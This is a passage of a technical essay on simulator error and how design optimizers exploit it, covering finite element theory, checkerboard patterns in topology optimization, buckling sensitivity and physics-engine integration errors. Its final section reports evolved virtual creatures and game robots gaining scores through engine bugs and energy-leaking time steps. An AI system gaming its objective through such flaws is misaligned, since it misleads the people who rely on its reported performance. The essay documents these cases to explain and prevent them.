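Suppose a simulator predicts that a loaded beam will sag by 10.4 mm, and a laboratory measures 10.0 mm. The comparison error is 0.4 mm. The grid contributes an uncertainty of 0.1 mm, the stiffness and thickness entered into the program contribute 0.3 mm, and the instrument contributes 0.2 mm. Together these give an uncertainty of √0.14, or about 0.37 mm, so the model-form error is probably between 0.03 and 0.77 mm. If the instrument were accurate only to 2 mm, we could learn very little about the model from the same close agreement.

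Close agreement can also come from two errors that cancel. Roache points out that when a program contains an unnoticed coding error, a successful comparison validates the intended model plus the error, and people who program the model correctly will get different results. Adjusting a model's parameters to fit measurements has a similar weakness. Oberkampf and Trucano say it is useful for predictions very close to those measurements but rarely addresses the model's underlying faults. When an optimizer changes the design, errors that cancelled in laboratory comparisons may no longer cancel.

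The procedure in V&V 20 gives the model's error only at the conditions of the experiment. The conditions of all the experiments together form the domain of validation, and confidence in a new prediction depends on how close it is to that domain. If experiments cover the middle 80% of the range of every design parameter, they cover 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible designs with ten parameters, and about two designs in ten billion with a hundred. Optimizers also tend to push parameters to the ends of their ranges, so the final design is even less likely to be inside the domain.

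For some physics, though, a new shape can still fall within the conditions already tested. The equations of elasticity relate stress to strain separately at each point of the material, so tests on small steel samples support the stress–strain law for a bracket of any shape, provided that the strain everywhere in the bracket stays within the tested range. The designer can check the strain after the simulation. This argument does not cover effects that the equations leave out, such as the sudden buckling of a thin strut or slip in a bolted joint, and an optimizer can easily produce thin struts. It is also much harder to apply to friction, which depends on the finish, wear and cleanliness of the two surfaces.

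### What theory guarantees for static elasticity

Static elasticity and steady heat conduction are linear elliptic problems, in which the solution at each point depends on the conditions everywhere on the boundary. Mathematicians have proved results for these problems that hold for every load and shape in a broad class, not just the cases that have been tested.

The proofs use the weak form of the equations. Multiplying the rod equation by any test function v that vanishes at the ends, and integrating by parts, gives

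a(u, v) = ℓ(v), where a(u, v) = ∫ k u′v′ dx and ℓ(v) = ∫ f v dx.

Here k is the conductivity, or the stiffness if the rod is an elastic bar. The theory needs two properties of a. It must be bounded, meaning that |a(u, v)| ≤ M‖u‖‖v‖ for some constant M. It must also be coercive, meaning that

a(u, u) ≥ α‖u‖²

for some positive α. In elasticity, a(u, u) is twice the stored energy, so coercivity means that every deformation costs energy in proportion to the square of its size. This is true of any body that supports hold firmly in place.

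Under these conditions the Lax–Milgram theorem guarantees that a solution exists. The solution is unique because the difference w between any two solutions satisfies a(w, w) = 0, and coercivity then forces w to be zero. The solution also depends continuously on the load. Since α‖u‖² ≤ a(u, u) = ℓ(u) ≤ ‖ℓ‖‖u‖, the norm of the solution is at most ‖ℓ‖/α, so a small change in the load causes only a proportionally small change in the solution.

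Céa's lemma extends the guarantee to the computed solution. The finite element method, the usual one for structures, divides the body into small elements and looks for a solution u_h among simple functions, such as those that are linear on each element. The error u − u_h satisfies a(u − u_h, v) = 0 for every such function v, and so

α‖u − u_h‖² ≤ a(u − u_h, u − u_h) = a(u − u_h, u − v) ≤ M‖u − u_h‖‖u − v‖.

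Dividing by α‖u − u_h‖ gives

‖u − u_h‖ ≤ (M/α) ‖u − v‖ for every v.

The error in the computed solution is therefore at most M/α times the error in the best approximation the mesh allows. The lemma holds on any mesh, however coarse. A coarse mesh may give an inaccurate answer, but unless M/α is large, the error will not be much larger than the smallest one possible on that mesh.

### What the constants depend on

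For the rod, M/α is the highest stiffness divided by the lowest. In two or three dimensions, α also depends on the body's shape and becomes small for slender parts, while M becomes large for nearly incompressible materials such as rubber. An optimizer controls several of these properties. Programs that optimize a structure's layout often represent empty space as a material a billion times softer than the solid, which makes M/α at least a billion.

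The bound improves if the error is measured by its strain energy. The factor M/α then becomes 1, and the finite element solution is as close to the exact solution as the mesh allows. With linear elements and a smooth solution, halving the element size halves the error. At the tip of a crack, it only divides the error by about 1.4. The exact stress at a sharp internal corner is infinite, so a design score based on peak stress there grows without limit as the mesh gets finer.

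The lemma does not rule out exploits, and a related identity shows where to expect one. Engineers often score a structure by its compliance, ℓ(u), the work done by a fixed load, which is low for a stiff structure. With firm supports and exact integration, the error in the compliance is

ℓ(u) − ℓ(u_h) = a(u − u_h, u − u_h),

which is never negative. The computed structure is always at least as stiff as the exact one. For example, take a bar with k = 1, fixed at one end and free at the other, under a uniform load of 1. Its exact compliance is 0.3333. One linear element gives 0.2500, two give 0.3125 and four give 0.3281. Every one of these errors makes the bar look better than it is, and a search for the stiffest design will tend to favour designs on which this error is large.

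A designer can limit the effect by restricting the search. If all designs have a fixed minimum feature size and the stiffness ratio has an upper limit, a fine enough mesh brings the error below any chosen e for all of them at once, which is the uniform error bound that the 2e guarantee requires. Engineers rarely calculate the constants and rely on mesh refinement instead, but the theory shows that refinement will work.

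### Light and resonance

Maxwell's equations for light at a single frequency are also linear, but they are not coercive. Light between two perfect mirrors gives a one-dimensional version:

−u″ − κ²u = f,

where u is zero at both mirrors and κ is proportional to the frequency. The quantity that has to stay positive is now

a(u, u) = ∫ (u′² − κ²u²) dx.

For u = sin(πx) this is (π² − κ²)/2, which is negative when κ exceeds π. At κ = π it is zero and the cavity resonates. The field can then persist without a source, so the solution is no longer unique.

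Take f = sin(πx) and κ² = 9.8, slightly below the resonance at π² = 9.870. The scheme from the heat conduction test gives these fields at the middle of the cavity:

| Grid cells | Computed field |
|---|---|
| 8 | −17.7 |
| 16 | 26.4 |
| 32 | 16.2 |
| 64 | 14.8 |
| Exact | 14.4 |

With 16 cells, the scheme was accurate to 0.3% for heat conduction, but here it is wrong by more than 80%. With 8 cells, even the sign is wrong. The grid shifts the resonance from κ² = 9.870 to 9.838 with 16 cells and to 9.743 with 8. An optimizer that tuned the frequency to maximize the field on the 16-cell grid would choose κ² = 9.838, where the computed field is infinite and the true one is about 32. The cavity is idealized because it has no losses, but at least on paper it counts against the strong form of the claim, because a search would exploit discretization error even though the problem is linear and the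 program is correct.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the exact problem has a unique solution. Suitable finite element methods then satisfy a bound like Céa's once the mesh is fine enough, whereas Céa's lemma for static elasticity does not require a minimum fineness. The fineness required depends on the frequency and the design, and it increases as a resonance gets closer.

Losses make the problem milder. Real optical devices absorb light or let it escape, which limits the height of a resonance and spreads it over a range of frequencies. The quality factor, Q, is roughly the resonant frequency divided by the width of that range. The 16-cell grid shifts the resonant frequency by 0.16%, which hardly matters for a device with a Q of 10, whose resonance is 10% wide. For a Q of 10,000, the shift is 16 times the width, so the simulated device would respond at a frequency where the real one barely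 responds. In theory, devices designed for a broad band of wavelengths should therefore transfer more easily than sharp resonators.

Phase error also grows with the length of the device. With 20 grid points per wavelength, a one-dimensional second-order scheme gets the phase of a wave wrong by about 1.5 degrees per wavelength. Piggott and colleagues' splitter is only about six wavelengths across, measured in silicon, so the error would be roughly 9 degrees. Over 100 wavelengths it would be 148 degrees, almost enough to turn a peak into a trough. Longer devices therefore need more points per wavelength to reach the same accuracy.

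The equations of elasticity also lose coercivity when the load oscillates quickly enough, so a designer tuning a vibrating beam faces the same difficulty as one tuning an optical cavity. Electrostatics avoids this difficulty because its equations are coercive.

Many optical programs step Maxwell's equations forward in time instead of solving them at one frequency. For these programs, Roy cites Lax's equivalence theorem, which applies to well-posed linear problems but not to nonlinear equations. The theorem covers schemes that reproduce the problem's equations as the grid and time steps shrink. The solution such a scheme computes converges to the exact one if and only if the scheme is stable, meaning that errors do not grow as it advances.

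### Friction and turbulence

Most of the guarantees still hold for contact without friction. When an elastic body rests on a rigid surface and small-strain theory applies, it takes the shape that minimizes energy without crossing the surface. There is only one such shape if the body cannot slide or tip freely, and mathematicians have proved a version of Céa's lemma for this problem.

With friction, the solution is no longer the minimum of an energy, because in Coulomb's law the largest sideways force a contact can resist is proportional to the force pressing the surfaces together, which is itself unknown. For elastic bodies, the standard proofs that a solution exists and is unique require a small enough friction coefficient. For perfectly rigid bodies, a given motion may be consistent with several sets of contact forces, or with none.

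Impacts also break continuous dependence. If a box lands almost flat, a tiny change in its tilt determines which corner hits first and therefore which way it spins, so no constant α bounds the change in the motion in terms of the change in the tilt. Refining the time step also helps less, because velocities jump at each impact and a fixed-step scheme that is second-order for smooth motion generally drops to first order. A tester can still verify a contact program on smooth problems, but good results there are weak evidence of how it behaves at an impact.

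The guarantees also fail for turbulent flow, but for a different reason. The viscous term is coercive, but the nonlinear term, which describes fluid carrying its own momentum, dominates at high speed. For steady flow, the standard uniqueness proof works only when the driving forces are weak compared with viscosity. Small disturbances grow rapidly in turbulent flow, so knowing that the initial error is small gives no useful bound on the error in the detailed flow later. Engineers therefore usually compute averages with a turbulence model, which adds a model-form error that refining the grid cannot remove.

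Even the numerical part of the error is hard to estimate. Roache cites a calculation of jets entering a cross-flow in which 2.4 million grid points were too few to make the computed velocities independent of the grid. Large eddy simulation computes the large eddies directly and models those smaller than a grid cell. Roache warns that the usual test of refining the grid can fail for this method, because an extremely fine grid resolves the small eddies while the model still adds their effect, so the program counts them twice.

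## Numerical experiments on false optima in linear elasticity and heat conduction

Static elasticity and heat conduction have the strongest guarantees of any physics discussed so far, yet optimizers regularly exploit solvers for both. The best-known example is a checkerboard of solid and empty cells, whose stiffness ordinary finite elements greatly overestimate. Some engineers at first thought the pattern was an efficient structure.

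### Density-based topology optimization

Topology optimization decides where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. The density method divides the available space into small cells and gives each a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The designer sets the total amount of material, and the optimizer looks for the arrangement that minimizes an objective, usually the compliance. Allowing intermediate densities lets the optimizer use gradients. For compliance, the adjoint solution λ equals the displacement, so computing the gradient doesn't require a second simulation.

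A workshop can't make half-density steel, so the designer wants every cell to end up full or empty. The usual method, solid isotropic material with penalization (SIMP), multiplies a cell's stiffness by ρᵖ, where ρ is the cell's density and p is often 3. With p = 3, a half-dense cell uses half the material of a full cell but has only one eighth of its stiffness, so intermediate densities use material inefficiently.

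### Why a checkerboard looks stiff

The simplest square elements have four nodes, one at each corner. Two solid cells that touch only at a corner share a node, so the solver lets force or heat pass between them as if they were properly joined, even though almost nothing passes through a single point in reality.

Heat conduction allows a short calculation of the error. Take a large checkerboard whose cells have densities ½ + δ and ½ − δ, with p = 3 and one four-node element per cell, and apply a uniform temperature gradient. The unequal heat flows from the four cells around each node cancel, so a straight-line temperature solves the discrete equations exactly. The computed conductivity is therefore the plain average of the two cells' conductivities:

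½[(½ + δ)³ + (½ − δ)³] = 1/8 + (3/2)δ².

The exact conductivity of a fine two-dimensional checkerboard is the geometric mean, (¼ − δ²)^(3/2).

| δ | Computed conductivity | Exact conductivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.081 |
| 0.4 | 0.365 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 |

All four rows use the same amount of material. As the contrast grows, the computed conductivity quadruples while the exact value falls to zero. The last computed value is physically impossible, because no mixture of half conductor and half empty space can have a conductivity above one third in every direction.

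This error grows smoothly with δ, so the gradient leads the optimizer to it, whereas gradient search may miss an isolated bug. The penalty increases the benefit of alternating the cells. With p = 1, the computed conductivity is ½ for every δ, so alternating them doesn't improve the result. With p = 3, it raises the computed conductivity substantially, because the penalty on half-dense material does not apply to a checkerboard.

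Refining the grid reveals the error only slowly. The computed conductivity of the full checkerboard drops from 0.50 to 0.31 with four elements in each cell, and to 0.24 with sixteen. Convergence is also slow in elasticity. *On exact relations for the calculation of effective properties of composite* (2012) examines a checkerboard in which one material is about 25,000 times as stiff in shear as the other. One of the checkerboard's two shear stiffnesses needed a grid of 128 by 128 elements to settle, and the other needed 256 by 256.

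According to Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, people once believed that the checkerboard pattern was some sort of optimal microstructure. In 1995, Díaz and Sigmund compared its stiffness on a finite element grid with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the pattern's advantage was artificial.

### The compliance identity

Checkerboards are an extreme case of the bias described earlier, by which a computed structure is never less stiff than the exact one. Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, prove it in a few lines. The exact solution u satisfies a(u, v) = ℓ(v) for every allowed v, and the computed solution u_h satisfies the same equation for every v that the mesh can represent. Choosing v to be u or u_h gives

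a(u, u) = ℓ(u), a(u, u_h) = ℓ(u_h), a(u_h, u_h) = ℓ(u_h).

Let w be the error, u − u_h. Expanding its squared energy norm, a(w, w), and substituting these three values gives

a(w, w) = ℓ(u) − 2ℓ(u_h) + ℓ(u_h) = ℓ(u) − ℓ(u_h),

or, rearranged,

true compliance = computed compliance + squared energy norm of the error.

An optimizer that minimizes the computed compliance therefore minimizes the true compliance minus the error. Increasing the error by one unit lowers this objective as much as reducing the true compliance by one unit. The solver underestimates the compliance of every design, so the bias is present before the search begins, whereas the optimizer's curse arises from selecting among designs.

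The bias has a definite sign only for scores like compliance, where the load on the structure also defines the score. For other linear scores, such as the displacement at a chosen point, the error is a(u − u_h, z), where z is the exact adjoint solution. This error can be positive or negative, so some designs will look worse than they are, but a search can still exploit those that look better than they are.

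### Six designs on a finer grid

In *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, Pimanov and Oseledets (2017) measured the effect on a uniformly heated square plate. Part of the plate's edge stays at zero temperature and the rest is insulated. The optimizer can cover 40% of the plate with a good conductor, and it minimizes an objective proportional to the average temperature. They divided the plate into 64 by 64 design cells, set p = 4, and produced six designs by different methods. They then kept each design fixed and recomputed its temperature on finer grids, up to 512 by 512.

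| How they produced the design | Cost on the 64 grid (× 10⁻⁵) | Cost on the 512 grid (× 10⁻⁵) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One four-node element per cell (checkerboard) | 4.57 | 5.25 | 15% |
| Four four-node elements per cell | 4.46 | 4.80 | 8% |
| One higher-order element per cell | 4.72 | 5.03 | 7% |
| Filter with a small radius | 5.04 | 5.49 | 9% |
| Filter with a large radius | 6.24 | 6.45 | 3% |
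| Penalty on the estimated error | 4.63 | 4.76 | 3% |

The objective being minimized rises for every design on the fine grid, as the identity implies. On the coarse grid, the checkerboard is 1% better than the design found with the error penalty, but on the fine grid it is 10% worse, so a designer who relied on the coarse grid would have chosen the wrong one.

The 15% understates the checkerboard's error. Even on the finest grid, its estimated error is of the same order as its cost, and Pimanov and Oseledets expect the cost to rise further. The checkerboard still scores better than the two filtered designs at 512, but we can't conclude from the table that it is actually better.

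Small differences between the other designs mean little, because these searches stop at local minima. The search that produced the checkerboard was minimizing the objective on the 64 grid, yet the design in the second row has a lower objective value on that grid. Pimanov and Oseledets also found that a slight change in the penalty could lead to a different local minimum. The gap between 4.76 and 4.80 could easily be luck, but the gap between 4.76 and 5.25 is harder to dismiss because theory predicts it and the error estimates support it.

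### Penalizing the estimated error

The error penalty works without a fine grid. In the exact solution, the heat that leaves one element equals the heat that enters its neighbour. In a computed solution the two differ, and the jumps at the edges indicate how large the error is. The estimator E adds up the squares of these jumps, weighted by element size and conductivity, together with a term for the heat balance inside each element. The optimizer then minimizes

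computed cost + C × E

for some constant C. If the squared error is at most C × E, the identity makes this sum an upper bound on the true cost, so a design with a low sum must really perform well.

For quasi-monotonic designs, a theorem gives a suitable C that depends only on the shape of the elements. A design is quasi-monotonic if the conductivity has only one peak on a small circle around any node. When every cell is either solid or empty, a design violates this condition only where two solid cells meet at a corner with empty cells on either side. A checkerboard has such a pair at every interior node, so the theorem does not cover the checkerboard designs that caused the trouble.

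Checkerboards disappeared once C exceeded about 0.09, and above about 0.6 the final designs were quasi-monotonic, although nothing in the search required it. Pimanov and Oseledets call this surprising and have no proof that it must happen. They chose C = 1.2, the value used in the table, by checking results on the fine grid, so the theorem does not guarantee that the penalized cost is a bound. The penalty still separates the designs well in practice. With C = 1.2, the penalized cost on the coarse grid is about 5.2 for the last design in the table and 7.7 for the checkerboard. Solving the extra adjoint problem nearly doubles the computing time.

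The idea of minimizing an upper bound came from Ovchinnikov, Zorin and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust regularization of topology optimization problems with aposteriori error estimators*. They estimated the error by comparing each solution with one on a finer mesh, and got their best results when they penalized the error so heavily that reducing it took priority over reducing the computed objective. Searches against learned models use the same principle, called pessimism.

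Ovchinnikov and colleagues also show that a density method can go wrong by relying on intermediate densities. On a similar heated plate, a SIMP design with intermediate densities had an objective value (lower is better) 2.46 times that of a plate made entirely of good conductor. Rounding every cell to full or empty raised this ratio to 7.42. Their own method, which never uses intermediate densities, reached 3.53. Much of the SIMP design's apparent performance depended on a material that nobody could make, and a finer grid would not have revealed that.

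### Filters and better elements

Most designers prevent checkerboards with a filter. The original version, which Sigmund introduced in 1994, leaves the solver alone and changes the gradient. If sᵢ is the slope of the cost with respect to the density of cell i, the optimizer replaces sₖ with

Σ Hᵢ ρᵢ sᵢ / (ρₖ Σ Hᵢ),

where Hᵢ is the filter radius minus the distance from cell k to cell i, and both sums cover the cells within the radius. With a radius of 1.5 cells, a cell has weight 1.5, each of its four side neighbours has weight 0.5, and each diagonal neighbour has weight 0.09. Neighbouring cells then receive similar slopes, and the optimizer loses its incentive to alternate them.

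The filter radius also sets a minimum width for bars, which suits manufacturing but rules out fine structure that may be useful. That is probably why the design with the large filter has a 36% higher objective value on the fine grid than the one with the error penalty. Sigmund and Petersson recommended the filter for its good results but called it purely heuristic, since the modified derivatives need not be the gradient of any known objective function. They advised strongly against smoothing the image of the finished design, because this hides the checkerboard without correcting the objective value.

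Many newer programs, including the MATLAB optimization package *STORX* (2026), average the densities instead of the slopes. This approach has a firmer mathematical basis. In *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, Papadopoulos (2022) proved that with suitable regularization, such as density filtering, each isolated local minimum of the exact problem has a sequence of computed designs that converges to it as the mesh gets finer. Good designs without checkerboards therefore exist on fine meshes, but the proof does not guarantee that an optimizer will find them.

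Higher-order elements, with eight or nine nodes, address the cause more directly but are less reliable. According to Sigmund and Petersson, they prevent checkerboards under SIMP only if p is small enough. In one example it had to be below 2.29, but designers commonly use 3. These elements also take much longer to compute. Extra unknowns do not always help. Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009), in *Effects of planar element formulation and numerical integration order*, tested four-node elements that also allow the nodes to rotate, and found exactly the same checkerboard stiffness as with standard ones. Changing how the program integrates over quadratic elements did reduce that stiffness.

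Hexagonal elements avoid checkerboards because two hexagons that touch always share a whole edge. *HoneyTop90* (2022) compares square and hexagonal elements on a beam with no filter and p = 3, using meshes of 90 by 30 and 180 by 60 elements. Only the square elements produced checkerboards, and they did so at both mesh sizes.

None of these elements prevents mesh dependence, which Sigmund and Petersson treat as a separate problem. Their example is a beam whose design became much more intricate when they refined the mesh from 600 elements to 5,400. This comes from the optimization problem itself, not from solver error. Splitting one hole into several smaller ones generally improves the true objective, so the continuous problem has no best design, and each finer mesh allows a more finely divided one. A filter with a fixed physical radius prevents this by limiting how fine the structure can get.

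The checkerboard refutes the strong form of the claim, because an ordinary gradient search exploits discretization error in a correctly implemented solver for linear, coercive equations. It fits the weak form well, because the error is large on an identifiable class of designs, refining the mesh reveals it, and designers can exclude those designs or penalize the error.

### Buckling

Refinement cannot reveal an effect that the equations leave out. Small-strain elasticity balances forces on the undeformed shape, so it cannot predict buckling, in which a compressed bar suddenly bows sideways.

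For example, a steel strut one metre long and 20 mm square, pinned at both ends, buckles at about 26 kN. This load comes from Euler's formula, π²EI/L², where E is the steel's stiffness, I measures the cross-section's resistance to bending, and L is the strut's length. Four separate struts of the same length, each 10 mm square, have the same total cross-section, so linear elasticity gives them the same compliance as the single strut. But each thin strut buckles at 1.6 kN, and the four together carry only 6.6 kN. At 26 kN the computed strain in either design is about 0.03%, well within the range where steel is linear, so both would pass a strain check. An optimizer that scores only compliance would rate the two designs equally, even though the single strut can carry four times the load.

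*Towards end-to-end optimization in multimaterial 3D printing* (2026) keeps the applied loads moderate because optimized members can buckle. A more general solution is to compute the buckling load and require a minimum value, but this can introduce new errors. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) describes artificial buckling in nearly empty cells. If the assumed stiffness of such a cell falls faster than the stress assigned to it, the simulation can predict that empty space buckles first. The same paper reports localized computed buckling in fully solid regions where stress concentrates, although real material there would reach its stress limit before it buckled. These errors make a design look worse than it is, so they may drive the optimizer away from good designs.

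### Imperfections in optimized columns

A computed buckling load normally applies to a perfect structure. Warner Koiter showed in his 1945 thesis how small imperfections, such as undulations or variations in thickness, change the load at which a structure buckles. TU Delft's *Influence of imperfections on the buckling load* explains that these imperfections matter especially for thin shells.

Optimization can create this sensitivity in structures that would not otherwise have it. *Mode Interaction in Structures* (Byskov, 2004) describes a truss column made of long parallel rods, called chords, joined by light bracing. The whole column can buckle, or the chords can buckle between the braces. Making one buckling load much higher than the other seems to waste material, so a simple optimization makes them equal. The two kinds of buckling then combine to make the column sensitive to small imperfections,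 although neither kind does so by itself.

Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt first analysed this column by assuming that its axis is straight and its chords are slightly bent. A calculation along those lines shows how the two kinds of buckling interact. Suppose each length of chord between braces has an initial bow of height b. At a fraction n of the chord's own buckling load, the bow has grown to b/(1 − n). A bowed rod shortens more under each added unit of load than a straight one does, and its stiffness falls to a fraction

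1 / [1 + (b²/2r²)/(1 − n)³]

of a straight rod's. Here r is the radius of gyration, which is a quarter of the diameter for a solid round rod. The buckling load of the whole column is proportional to the stiffness of its chords. If both buckling loads of the perfect column are equal, the imperfect column buckles at a fraction p of that load, where

p = 1 / [1 + (b²/2r²)/(1 − p)³], or (1 − p)⁴ = (b²/2r²) p.

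For chords 20 mm thick, a bow of 0.5 mm makes b/r equal to 0.1 and p equal to 0.75, so the column loses a quarter of its strength. A bow of 0.05 mm still reduces the strength by 8%. If the chords' buckling load is twice that of the whole column, the 0.5 mm bow reduces the strength by only 3.5%.

In the earlier notation, this loss is part of R(p) − R(q), the difference between the design and the object made, not part of the simulator's error. The optimizer still causes most of it by selecting a design that is unusually sensitive to ordinary manufacturing tolerances. A score computed for perfect structures does not measure this sensitivity.

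Byskov points out that the "naive" design, in which the two buckling loads coincide, may still be the best. In the example, once both columns have the half-millimetre bow, the one with stronger chords carries as much as the naive design only if its perfect buckling load is at least 78% of the naive design's. If strengthening the chords takes so much material from the rest of the column that its perfect buckling load falls below this, the naive design carries more despite its sensitivity. The calculation also exaggerates the loss, because it treats each length of chord separately, whereas real chords run continuously past the braces. Byskov, whose own analysis included this continuity, found less sensitivity.

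Checking for sensitivity requires a suitable method. One that Byskov developed with John Hutchinson gives good results for a truss column with pinned ends. For the same column with clamped ends, it wrongly predicts no sensitivity, because the contributions from different parts of the column cancel in the formula. Koiter's method, which lets the size of the local buckles vary along the column, avoids this error.

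## Case reports of evolved creatures that exploited physics engines

A physics engine simulates solid bodies in small time steps, accounting for forces, joints and collisions at each step. Most of what we know about how optimizers exploit these engines comes from anecdotes. Typically, a researcher rewards simulated creatures for moving and then sees one do something physically impossible.

Some of the most famous anecdotes don't involve an engine error. When Karl Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A real tower would fall too, so the fault was in the objective, and Sims corrected it by letting each creature settle before the test began. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes swimmers that started folded up and scored by unfolding, which shifted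 their centre of mass. We leave such cases aside. The remaining cases depend on the simulator's error, S(p) − R(p), and not on imperfect manufacture, because nobody built these creatures.

### Sims's creatures

Sims evolved bodies made of blocks, together with the networks that controlled their joints. A typical run bred a population of 300 for 50 to 100 generations, so it could test up to 30,000 creatures. The web page for his video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), mentions a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

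Three of the exploits involved errors in the physics. In some runs, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting their own bodies with them. A real body can't propel itself this way, because the limb and the body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, but a bug in the program broke the conservation of momentum. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Sims co-wrote, describes the other two. Creatures bred for jumping knocked the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered a collision error and threw them into the air. The swimmers that twitched small body parts gained energy from forward Euler, the method the program first used to advance time.

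Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. The simulator he published that year used a more accurate method that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step, which it also shortened when bodies sank too far into each other. He probably added these features partly to fix such bugs, and the later creatures swam by paddling or wriggling.

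Even those swimmers might not work in real water. The simulator applied drag to each moving surface but did not simulate the movement of the water. This is a model-form error, so changing the time step cannot correct it.

### How a time step creates energy

A mass on a spring shows where the twitching swimmers got their energy. Let x be its position, v its velocity and −w²x its acceleration, where w is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. Its energy per unit of mass,

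E = ½(v² + w²x²),

never changes in reality. Forward Euler computes the next state from the old position and velocity, as if both stayed constant for the whole time step h:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x.

Substituting these into the formula for the energy gives

new E = ½(v − hw²x)² + ½w²(x + hv)² = (1 + w²h²) E,

because the two terms that contain xv cancel. The energy therefore grows at every step, whatever the mass is doing. If wh is 0.1, it grows by 1% a step, and after 1,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, it is 21,000 times too large.

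Fast motion gains far more energy than slow motion. Suppose the time step is a thousandth of a second and the test lasts ten seconds, as in Sims's walking trials. An undamped limb that swings once a second gains 48% in energy over the test, while one that swings five times a second ends with about 19,000 times the energy it started with. Small parts are well suited to fast motion because, in Sims's simulator, a joint's strength depended on the cross-section of the parts it joined, while their mass depended on their volume.

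Drag prevents this energy growth only if the time step h is short enough. If drag slows the mass at a rate of c times its velocity, the factor becomes 1 − ch + w²h² on average, so the computed energy grows whenever w²h is larger than c. Gaffer On Games' *Integration Basics*, a tutorial for game programmers, shows this happening to a 1 kg mass on a lightly damped spring, with w² = 15 and c = 0.1. With these values, the computed energy grows at any step longer than 1/150 of a second. At 100 steps a second, it grows 20-fold in a minute, while the real spring's energy falls by a factor of 400.

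This exploit needs neither contact nor friction, and the spring equation is linear. The error increases smoothly with frequency, so a search that makes small changes can reach larger errors step by step, just as a gradient search does with the checkerboard error. By contrast, a creature gains nothing from the corner collisions until it hits itself in the right way.

### What semi-implicit integration fixes

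A small change to the method prevents the steady growth. Semi-implicit Euler, also called symplectic Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

new v = v − hw²x

new x = x + h(new v).

The computed energy still fluctuates, but the quantity

v² + w²x² − hw²xv

stays exactly constant. The last term is never larger than wh/2 times the sum of the other two, so as long as wh is below 2, the highest energy is at most (1 + wh/2)/(1 − wh/2) times the lowest, however long the simulation runs.

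| wh | Steps per oscillation | Forward Euler: energy multiplies each step by | Semi-implicit Euler: highest energy divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 628 | 1.0001 | at most 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 1.01 | at most 1.11 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2 | at most 3 |
| 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 | at most 39 |
| 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | no limit |

The guarantee is useful only when the time step is short compared with the period of the motion. At wh = 1.9 the energy is bounded but can vary 39-fold, and at wh = 2.1 it eventually grows by a factor of about 3.5 each step. A shorter step would prevent this but make the simulation take longer. In *Numerical Methods*, a talk on game physics, Catto (2015) presents the choice of method as a trade-off between performance and accuracy.

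The guarantee also requires the spring to stay attached, but a foot touches the ground and leaves it again. Suppose a ball hits a perfectly elastic wall at 1 metre per second, and the engine treats the wall as a stiff spring. The ball should bounce off at the same speed. Let the time step be 0.01 seconds and w²h² be 1.5 while the ball touches the wall. For each centimetre the ball sinks into the wall, its velocity then changes by 1.5 metres per second in one step.

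A ball moving at 1 metre per second is exactly at the surface of a wall at one time step and a centimetre inside it at the next, before the engine has applied any force to push it out. After another step it is half a centimetre deep and moving outward at 0.5 metres per second. One step later it has left the wall at 1.25 metres per second, with 56% more energy than it had on arrival. If the engine first detects the ball at a depth of 0.4 centimetres, the ball leaves at only 0.8 metres per second and loses 36% of its energy.

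Over all possible depths the average gain is only 7%, so a test with randomly thrown balls would make the error look small. But the engine repeats the same motion exactly, so an optimizer can select a creature whose feet land when the gain is large. Random variation in the simulation makes this timing harder to exploit. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), which evolves controllers for small wheeled robots, cites work by Jakobi and colleagues showing that careful validation and suitable noise narrow the gap between simulation and reality. The researchers also checked each component of their simulated robot before using it.

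Optical programs that step Maxwell's equations through time usually update the electric and magnetic fields alternately, much like semi-implicit Euler, and have a similar stability limit. The fastest vibration the grid can support depends on the cell size and the speed of light in the material, which is higher in air than in silicon. A time step short enough for air is therefore short enough for every arrangement of silicon and air on that grid. But a creature's fastest vibration depends on its limbs, so a search that can redesign the limbs may push that vibration past the stability limit.

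### Exploits of collisions and bugs

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a program that used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that these were less stable. The search could therefore lengthen the time step by reducing the number of cells, and it produced robots with only a few. The long steps let the lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out again supplied free energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

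The bouncing ball shows why creatures gain more energy from the error when the time step is longer. A cell can sink into the ground by as much as its speed times the time step before the program reacts. If the ground acts as a spring, the energy gained is proportional to the square of that depth, so doubling the step quadruples it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the fix combined more damping at the ground, a larger minimum body size and a different rule for the time step.

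Taylor and Massey had similar trouble when they rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. They generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds, at which even semi-implicit Euler would become unstable for vibrations faster than 6.4 cycles a second. Some creatures moved so violently that the engine computed wrong velocities and their body parts flew off in random directions. Since the objective rewarded distance, this could have earned a high score. Taylor and Massey prevented that by stopping any test that produced too many engine warnings or implausibly high speeds. They also found weaknesses in other engines, including Havok, and expected that evolutionary searches would almost inevitably run into them.

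Robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. The developers fixed the bug before the game's release. The aircraft brakes that exploited numerical overflow are a similar case, but overflow is not specific to mechanics and can also occur in programs for optics or elasticity.

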